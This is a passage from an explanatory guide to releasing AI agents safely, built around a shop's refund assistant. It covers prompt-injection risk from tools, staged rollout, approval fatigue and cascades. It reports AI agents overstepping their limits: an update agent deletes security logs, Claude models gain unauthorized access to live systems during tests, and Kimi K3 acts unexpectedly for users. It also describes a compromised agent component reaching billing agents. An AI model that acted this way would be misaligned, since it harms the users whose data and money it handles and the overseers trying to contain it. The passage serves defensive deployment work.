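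These labels are easy to get wrong. Orders often contain delivery notes that customers typed, so the lookup may return untrusted text as well. A web search sends information out in its query, so it does more than read. Even the basic chat has two of the ingredients, because the customer's message is untrusted text and the reply sends information out. The chat is safe only if the lookup returns nothing but that customer's records, and ordinary code should enforce this.

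Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical, since an assistant with 12 tools has 220 possible sets of three. Developers can instead label each tool as in the table and use code to block any conversation that would combine all three properties. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which developers map how untrusted data could move through the whole system. The same idea can work during a run. For example, once the assistant has read a review, the code can block outgoing email until a person approves it.

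Blocking a tool makes the assistant less useful, so it is sometimes better to limit what the tool can do. If the email tool can send only a fixed confirmation to the address on the order, an attacker who injects an instruction can hardly use it to leak anything. But the shop can then no longer have the assistant write to suppliers.

Dividing the tools between agents doesn't remove the danger if the agents can pass each other anything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented support system in which a company adds another firm's scheduling component without properly reviewing its permissions. An attacker takes over the component. The agent checked its permissions only at startup, so it still accepts the old approvals, and the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permission at every request and isolating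 agents from each other.

The three-part check also covers only leaks. Untrusted text and a refund tool are enough for theft, even without private data. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs updates has permission to change files across a company's devices. An employee asks it to install a patch and tidy up the security logs, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs. The agent had permission to delete them, but the employee did not. To prevent this, the tool has to check the permissions of the person making the request as well as the agent's.

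### Releasing the assistant in steps

Giving the assistant more access in steps can limit the harm from faults the team hasn't found. IMDA suggests controlling a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. The cyber agencies recommend increasing access and autonomy gradually, and reducing them after failures. Neither document sets numerical thresholds, so the thresholds in the table are examples for the shop's refund agent.

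| Step | What the shop measures | What promotes it | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs beside the existing system, with no effect | How often it disagrees with employees, and who was right | In 500 cases, it makes no more serious mistakes than employees | Any action that takes real effect stops the trial |
| Reads records and answers customers | Wrong answers, leaks and injected instructions obeyed | Four weeks with wrong answers below the pass mark and no leaks | One leak |
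| Proposes actions, and a person approves each one | Wrong proposals, and planted errors that people approve | Under 1% of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and people catch 90% of planted errors | Over 3% of proposals are wrong, or people miss too many planted errors |
| Issues small refunds alone | Wrong refunds in a random audit, time to discovery and attempts to exceed the limits | An audit of 1,000 refunds finds losses within budget, and a practice shutdown works | Losses exceed the budget, or a refund goes to a stranger |
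| Handles more customers and larger refunds | The same measures, after each increase | Each higher limit passes the same audit | Results worsen, or the model or tools change |

Running the agent beside the existing system, often called shadow mode, is a good test of single decisions, such as whether to approve a refund, but a poor test of long conversations. If the agent would have asked for a photograph but the employee asked for an order number, the customer answers the employee, and the test doesn't show how the agent's conversation would have gone. An expert must also judge disagreements between the agent and the employee, because employees make mistakes too. In this step, the refund tool must be a dummy that records requests without paying them.

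Read-only access can still cause permanent harm, since nobody can take back a leaked address. A single leak therefore returns the assistant to an earlier stage, while a few wrong answers might not. The team should start with its own employees or a small group of customers, and run its prompt-injection tests before giving anyone else access.

The limits on small refunds belong in the refund tool, where the model can't change them. With a cap of $50 per refund and $500 a day, the shop can lose at most $500 a day, even if every refund is wrong or an attacker controls the model completely. A cap per refund alone wouldn't limit the daily loss. Losses could still reach $15,000 if nobody noticed them for 30 days, so the team has to measure how quickly it finds mistakes. It should audit a random sample of refunds, because customers rarely complain about being paid too much.

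The team can send the agent back to an earlier step only if the earlier system still works. The shop should keep the refund workflow running and practice switching to it, including when runs are half finished. The agencies recommend keeping the ability to return to an earlier version known to behave well. Restoring old software doesn't recover money, so the team also needs a list of every action the faulty version took.

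GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, followed a similar sequence when it introduced coding assistants across the government. The law firm Rajah & Tann describes the first phase in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, its account of the framework's May 2026 revision. Only GovTech's employees could use the assistants, on low-risk systems and without external tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a way to connect approved tools, tested its safeguards against attacks, and fixed early technical problems.

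### When people approve too much

The approval step seems the safest as long as people keep reading what they approve. At 30 seconds a request, checking 1,000 refunds a week takes more than eight hours. If the agent asked permission for ten actions in every run, checking the same refunds would take 83 hours, and employees would soon start approving requests without reading them.

Reviewers may also become less careful as the agent improves. IMDA warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well. If an agent is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers catch 90 percent of its mistakes, 5 wrong refunds go out for every 1,000 requests. If a better agent is wrong 1 percent of the time but reviewers catch only 40 percent of its mistakes, 6 go out. The catch rates are invented, but they show how the shop could end up with more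 wrong refunds after improving the agent.

Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, a news report, mentions that the revised framework recommends auditing human oversight with measures such as the override rate, or how often people reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rate could mean that the agent's proposals are good or that nobody is reading them. Planting a few wrong proposals each week shows which is true. Code must block these planted proposals from taking effect if somebody approves them.

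The best way to reduce fatigue is to ask for approval less often, and only when it matters. IMDA suggests asking before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when the agent does something unusual, with a short explanation instead of a long log. The cyber agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Companies in the case studies that Rajah & Tann describe draw the line in different places. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent, asks by default before editing files, running commands, making network requests or using external tools. It explains complex commands in plain English, and asks again about a suspicious command even if the user has approved it before. Dayos, an automation company, sorts the tickets its IT support agent receives into three tiers:

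- For low-severity, fully reversible actions, such as password resets, the agent acts alone and auditors check its work later.
- For moderately severe actions that are partly reversible, it proposes a fix and waits for approval.
- For severe actions that are hard to reverse, such as changing someone's permissions, it can't act at all.

The principle is sensible, but password resets may be in the wrong tier. An employee can reset a password again, but if the first request came from an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Whether the tier is right depends on how Dayos checks identity. A team should classify an action by its worst possible consequence, which may be much worse than the change itself.

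### How far official guidance goes

Both sets of official guidance support gradual adoption, but they differ on where it should end. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to plan for unexpected behavior until security practices, evaluations and standards mature. On a strict reading, the shop's refund agent shouldn't go live, because it handles payments and customers' records. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task could be reduced or eliminated, which would be simpler than any of the five stages. IMDA accepts agents that make payments if people approve the significant payments.

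The stricter position seems too broad for the refund agent, since a $50 payment to the card used for the purchase carries little risk. It is more convincing for an agent that can read every customer's file. The support for gradual release comes mainly from security experience and reasoning. Neither document compares organizations that released agents gradually with those that didn't, and in the case studies companies describe their own systems.

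Gradual release becomes harder when agents from different organizations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides deployments by how much governance the agents share.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can act when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One organization governs every agent | The shop's complaints and deliveries agents | The shop |
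| Several organizations accept shared rules | The shop's agent buys from suppliers' agents in a marketplace | The shop for its own agent, and the marketplace under its rules |
| No central authority | The shop's agent deals with unknown agents on the web | The shop for its own agent, and otherwise only voluntary or public bodies |

The shop can send its own agent back a step, but that doesn't undo what another company's agent has already done. If the shop's agent mistakenly orders 5,000 boxes and the supplier's agent ships them, switching off the shop's agent won't stop the delivery. The shop and the supplier need to agree beforehand on safeguards, such as a delay during which the shop can cancel large orders, and they need logs that both can use to find out what happened. Until these are in place, a person at the shop should still approve orders to outside agents, even if refunds no longer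 need approval.

For a public chat service, moving into a less governed environment isn't entirely the organization's choice, although Reid and colleagues treat it as one. They report that consumers' agents are starting to use companies' customer services, so the shop's assistant may already be talking to other agents, whether or not the shop planned for it. Such agents can send messages much faster than people do, so a limit on requests per customer would help. It would also help to treat every message as untrusted, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

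Most deployments at the companies Reid and colleagues consulted were more cautious than this. These companies used agents mainly for internal work that people or software could check, or for narrow customer-facing jobs with strict limits. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen any company deliberately connect agents across business functions. They consulted only a selection of industry representatives, so their findings show common patterns but not how widespread each one is.

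### When the test environment fails

AI companies have also had to return systems to an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. OpenAI then used the failures to build new evaluations, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs, and gave users more visibility and control. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

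The sequence resembles the one recommended for the shop: limited use, a pause, a repair and a cautious return. It also shows why passing a gate isn't enough to justify full access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behavior, so testing before release must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or return to an earlier version. The post is the company's account of its own response, and it can't show that the new safeguards will catch the next unfamiliar failure.

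Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August 2026 post, discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do, and they reached the internet because another company had set up the test environment incorrectly. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

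Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and some of its training environments, then resumed most of them. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company planned changes to containment, monitoring and the models, along with new rules for outside testers, and assigned 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security.

The incidents call for different checks. Testing the environment's isolation could have revealed the misconfiguration before any model ran. That check would not have helped in the UK institute's test, where the connection was intentional. There, the testers needed limits on what the model could do with the connection, or a monitor that could stop the model.

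A shop can make the same mistake on a smaller scale by connecting its test copy of the order database to the live payment service. Every test refund then pays out real money, and the injection tests become real attacks on customers' accounts. Before the agent runs, a simple program should try every connection that ought to fail, including the payment service, outgoing email and the live database, and cancel the test if any of them succeeds. The test system should have its own passwords and keys, which don't work anywhere else, so that one wrong setting isn't enough to reach a real customer.

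## Skipping, mixing and removing stages

Building, testing and gradually releasing every stage can take months, so a team may reasonably ask whether it has to build them in order. The rule requires a team to build the stages in order and to keep a simpler system for comparison, but a team can do the second without the first. It might build an agent straight away, for example, and later run a plain workflow on the same tasks. The objections below are mostly good arguments against a fixed order, but not against keeping the simpler system.

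### Starting at a higher stage

Some tasks can't be done at the lower stages. Lee and colleagues, whose framework puts tools and agents last, give the example of an assistant that has to browse the web, run code and file support tickets within a single request. They consider it correct to start such a project with tools and an agent. A plain model would fail every request, so there is no need to test one first.

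The team can still test the parts separately. It can paste in the right web pages and check whether the model draws the correct conclusion, or give the model a finished diagnosis and ask it to write the text of the ticket. It is also worth spending an hour running the plain model on the full tasks, because if the model passes a task without filing a ticket, the grader is broken.

A fixed order can also waste work. Suppose the shop spends three months adding branches to its refund workflow for missing digits, lost parcels and split deliveries, then replaces the workflow with an agent. The branches are now useless, but the shop can still use the corrected documents, the checks in the refund tool and the test cases. It makes sense to keep improving whatever the next stage will reuse, and to stop work on the rest once the remaining failures are ones the current stage can't fix. In the gate example,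 50 of the workflow's 88 failures were of this kind.

Fine-tuning is probably the stage where it is easiest to waste money. With the invented figures used earlier, training paid for itself after 100,000 requests. A shop that handles 10,000 requests a year would need ten years to recover the cost, and would want a newer model long before then.

A team that starts building at a higher stage can still release at a lower one. The shop, for example, could build the agent first and have a person approve its refunds for the first few months.

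### Models trained to use tools

The plain model was a natural place to start when tools were an addition to a finished model. Developers now train many models to use tools. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the company Moonshot AI, describes reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools. The model attempts a task, and training makes the behavior that succeeded more likely. The report gives these scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects:

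| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% |

Kimi K2.5 has the lowest score without tools and the highest with them. A team that chose its model before adding tools would have rejected the one that did best with them. The figures come from K2.5's own developer, but it still seems right that a team should give candidate models the tools they will have in use before comparing them.

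The team still needs the score without tools to measure what the tools contribute, and it only has to switch them off to get that score. The contribution can change between model versions. Kimi (2026) reported that the newer Kimi K3 scored 43.5 percent on the same exam without tools and 56.0 percent with them. Tools added 12.5 points for K3, compared with 20.1 for K2.5. Even as a share of the questions each model missed without tools, the gain fell from 29 to 22 percent.

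### Models trained to direct other agents

Moonshot also trained K2.5 to run what it calls an agent swarm, in which an orchestrator creates other agents as it needs them and runs them in parallel. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?*, the training changed only the orchestrator. If Moonshot had trained the workers at the same time, it couldn't have told from a wrong final answer whether the orchestrator had delegated badly or a worker had made a mistake.

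During training, the orchestrator tended either to do everything in sequence, which was safe, or to start many agents without dividing the work usefully. Moonshot discouraged both with extra rewards early on, then reduced those rewards to zero so that only success on the task counted. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a page about the later K2.6, describes swarms of up to 300 agents and 4,000 steps.

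In Moonshot's tests, the swarm did better than a single K2.5 agent. The swarm scored 78.4 percent on BrowseComp, and the single agent scored 60.6. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts into a table, the scores were 79.0 and 72.7. On an internal test that Moonshot designed to reward parallel work, they were 58.3 and 41.6.

The swarm's gain on BrowseComp shrinks from 17.8 points to 3.5 when the single agent can discard its accumulated history as its context fills up. With that change, Moonshot's single agent scored 74.9 percent.

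The swarm's advantage in speed is larger. On WideSearch, it took between just over a fifth and a third of the time a single agent needed to reach the same quality, and it saved the most time at the highest quality level. That matters if someone is waiting for the answer, but it doesn't necessarily save money.

A model trained to direct agents may not do it well in another company's software. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, including downloading batches of files, finding the cause of a computer fault and writing long surveys. All ten directed workers from the same pool of smaller models. Kimi K2.5, which had been trained to direct agents, came ninth with an average of 32.8 points, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4. K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer.

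The test may have been unfair to K2.5 because the orchestrators couldn't use tools themselves and the software hid part of each task from them. But average scores with the same workers ranged from 25.2 to 50.5 depending on the orchestrator, so a team that starts with several agents needs to test its chosen orchestrator in the software it plans to use.

### Whether stronger models still gain from a team

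If better models need less help from other agents, a team that starts with a multi-agent system may soon remove it. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared published results from older models with new runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short programming problems, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Team and test | Older model, one agent | Older model, team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, one agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash, team |
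|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT on HumanEval | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Self-collaboration on MBPP | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Debate on GSM8K | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

The team's lead shrank in every row. (The paper gives the first lead as 10.7 points, but the scores differ by 20.7.) A strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, but that explains only part of the change, because the teams also removed a smaller share of the single agent's failures. That share fell from 33 to 6 percent on MBPP and from 63 to 31 percent on HumanEval.

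Stronger models may not have caused the whole decline. The older scores came from the papers that introduced these teams, and Gao and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original benefit of self-collaboration and had to rewrite its prompts. If the first reports overstated the gain, the real decline was smaller than it appears.

The other reason comes from their own runs. When they moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, both systems solved more problems, but the number that only the team solved and the number that only the single agent solved hardly changed. The team's lead is the difference between those two numbers, so it can't have shrunk much.

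How much debate helped also depended on the difficulty of the problems. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 25.0 to 38.3 percent but used about 20 times as many tokens.

These BrowseComp scores from 2026 allow a rough check on harder tasks by comparing each model working alone with the same model working as a team. The K2.6 figures are Moonshot's, as reproduced in Labellerr's *Kimi K2.6 Is Open to Everyone*, and the Opus figures come from Anthropic's system card for that model.

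| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, with history discarded | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 | 14% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.2% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 | 17% |

The stronger models gain slightly fewer points, but the share of their failures removed is at least as large. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the developers ran these tests themselves. Still, there is no sign in the figures that the advantage will soon disappear on long searches.

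The size of the gain also depends on the scoring. Anthropic found that some answers to BrowseComp questions had leaked, and corrected both Opus scores. It marked three suspicious single-agent answers wrong without rerunning those questions. But it reran 11 of the team's questions with the leaks blocked, and the team still got 8 right. This difference may have lowered the single agent's score by up to 0.24 points, which is small but not trivial compared with the gain of 2.8 points.

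A team can also save money on a job that one strong model does better. The website claudefa.st reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5 directing cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 workers on the full BrowseComp test, where each problem needs about 31 million tokens of reading. The team scored 86.8 percent at $18.53 a problem, and Fable 5 alone scored 90.8 percent at $40.56. Each extra right answer from the single model therefore cost about $550. On an easier subset, with about 0.37 million tokens of reading per problem, the team lost its advantage over the single model. Delegation has a fixed cost, which the savings on a short reading task may not cover.

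*SwarmBench* offers independent evidence for one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 points as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone. Orchestrating raised its scores on six kinds of task but lowered them on batch downloads and fault-finding. Some of the gain might have come from other models among its workers, but choosing the best single model in the pool for each kind of task would have averaged only 26.6. The tasks were selected to suit several agents, and *SwarmBench* has no single-agent scores for the strongest orchestrators, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 gains as much as Haiku.

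Gao's claim therefore seems right for short problems that one agent nearly always solves. On long searches, 2026 models still score a few points higher when they work as a team, and a company has to decide whether that gain is worth the price.

### Passing on only the difficult cases

A company can use different stages for different requests. In an arrangement called a cascade, it tries a cheap stage first, checks the answer, and passes the request to a more expensive stage only if the check fails.

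Suppose the shop's first stage is right 78 percent of the time and costs 2 cents. A checker accepts 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. The second stage costs 40 cents and solves 60 percent of the requests it receives. That is a better rate for the price than it may seem, because the first stage has already answered most of these requests wrongly.

Of 1,000 requests, the first stage gets 780 right and 220 wrong. The checker accepts 741 of the right answers and 44 of the wrong ones, and passes on the remaining 215 requests. The second stage solves 129 of those, so the shop ends up with

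$$741 + 129 = 870$$

right answers, or 87 percent. The cost is

$$1{,}000\times\$0.02 + 215\times\$0.40 = \$106,$$

or about 11 cents a request. Sending everything to the second stage would cost 40 cents a request. The calculation treats the checker as free, which is nearly true if it is ordinary code. A model that charged 2 cents for each check would raise the cost to about 13 cents.

The result depends heavily on the checker. The table changes only its two acceptance rates.

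| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Requests passed on, per 1,000 | Final accuracy | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 220 | 91.2% | $0.108 |
| 95% | 20% | 215 | 87.0% | $0.106 |
| 90% | 39% | 212 | 82.9% | $0.105 |
| 95% | 60% | 127 | 81.7% | $0.071 |
| 80% | 80% | 200 | 74.4% | $0.100 |

The third row uses roughly the rates that Luo and colleagues measured for agents checking their own command-line work. With such a checker, the shop pays almost the same and loses about 4 points. The fourth row's cost is low because the checker approves most of the errors, so fewer requests reach the expensive stage. A team that tracked only cost would mistake this for an improvement.

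In the last row the checker does no better than chance, and the cascade is less accurate than the first stage alone. The general rule is that if a share $R$ of requests goes to the second stage, which solves a share $q$ of them, and the first stage had already answered a share $g$ of them correctly, accuracy changes by

$$R(q-g).$$

With the good checker, $g$ is 18 percent, so each request passed on gains 42 points on average. With the random checker, $g$ is 78 percent, so each one loses 18 points. The table probably understates accuracy with the random checker somewhat, because it holds $q$ at 60 percent. A random sample would contain more easy requests, so the second stage would probably solve more than 60 percent of them. But even if accuracy didn't fall, the shop would pay five times as much for very little benefit.

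Gao and colleagues tested cascades that start with a single agent and escalate to a team, and found that they matched or beat both the single agent and the team on all seven datasets. On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, the single agent scored 62.9 percent, the team 62.3 percent and the cascade 71.2 percent. The cascade could beat both because the single agent and the team solved different problems.

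These scores are best read as an upper limit. The paper's token counts match the cost formula exactly if the share of requests passed on equals the single agent's failure rate, so the comparison assumes a checker that never makes a mistake. A programmer with a complete set of tests may come close to this, but a shop that has to judge whether a reply shows an understanding of an unhappy customer will not.

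The savings also depend on how often the first stage succeeds. The cascade used 88 percent fewer tokens than the team on GSM8K, where the single agent solved 94 percent of problems. On a difficult set of programming problems, where the single agent solved 22.3 percent, it saved only 3 percent. If the first stage costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$ and the share of requests that stop at the first is $s$, the cascade is cheaper than always using the second stage only when

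$$c_1 < s\,c_2.$$

When answers are hard to check, developers can try to predict difficulty before either stage runs. Gao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate each math problem and sent only the hard ones to several agents. This was slightly more accurate than always using several agents, at half the cost. The problems were a mix of school and competition math, which probably made their difficulty easier to rate than that of refund requests.

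For refunds, the check has to come before the payment. Otherwise, the money may already have gone to the wrong customer by the time the second stage starts.

The handover between stages also needs testing. Kimi warns that K3's output may become very unstable if K3 takes over a session that another model began. The shop could instead start the second stage afresh with the customer's messages and the current records, leaving out the first model's reasoning. This also makes the second model less likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

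### Removing layers after an upgrade

A layer that made up for a weakness in an old model may do nothing for a new one. Discarding old history raised Kimi K2.5's BrowseComp score by 14.3 points. Kimi K3 can read a million tokens at once, about four times as many as K2.5 could in its tests, and compressing its history raised its score by only 0.8 points, from 90.4 to 91.2 percent. The two models used different methods of managing history, so the comparison isn't exact.

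K3's 90.4 percent is also higher than the scores of the K2.5 and K2.6 swarms. A company that had spent months improving an older swarm might have gained more by changing the model and removing the other agents. However, Moonshot reported all these scores itself, and later models can score higher on a public test if its answers have leaked.

The evidence on dropping an agent comes from outside the companies that sell models. The self-collaboration team had an analyst, a programmer and a tester. Gao and colleagues removed the tester because it didn't meaningfully improve accuracy. They also found that the analyst and tester sometimes raised so many unnecessary special cases that the programmer failed a task it might otherwise have completed.

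For retrieval, the closest evidence comes from the medical tests described earlier, in which Llama-3.1-8B did better on multiple-choice questions with no documents than with any of the four collections. That research comparison doesn't show what would happen in a product whose customers ask about private or recent facts. Anthropic's CORE-Bench score also rose with a less restrictive program, but the repairs to the tests may explain the increase.

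After an upgrade, the team should run the complete system on its gate tasks, then run it again without each layer in turn, putting each layer back before taking out the next. It should permanently remove only one layer at a time and retest after each removal. Suppose two checks each catch 90 percent of errors independently, and the system makes errors in 5 percent of cases. With both checks, 0.05 percent of cases go wrong. Removing either one raises this to 0.5 percent, an increase that a test of 400 tasks would probably miss. Removing both raises it to 5 percent, which the team would not discover by testing each removal separately.

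Removal also needs a different pass mark from addition, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. The team should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept. If dropping the agent saves 30 cents a request and each failure costs $12 of an employee's time, the break-even loss is

$$\frac{\$0.30}{\$12} = 2.5\text{ percentage points}.$$

Suppose the workflow and the agent now solve the same number of the 400 tasks, each including 16 that the other fails. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.8 to +2.8 points. The workflow may well be good enough, but the test hasn't quite ruled out a loss larger than 2.5 points. With the same rate of disagreement, about 490 tasks would be enough to rule it out.

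This test is unsuitable for layers that prevent rare harm. A limit on refunds may never be triggered in 400 ordinary tasks, so removing it could leave the score unchanged but would expose the shop to the loss it was meant to prevent. Limits and permission checks should stay unless the team has another reason to think they are unnecessary.

An upgrade can make such limits more important. Kimi warns that K3's training on long, difficult tasks can lead it to make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous, and recommends explicit limits on its behavior. A shop that moved to K3 might be able to remove its history compression but need a stricter rule about when the assistant must ask the customer before sending a refund.
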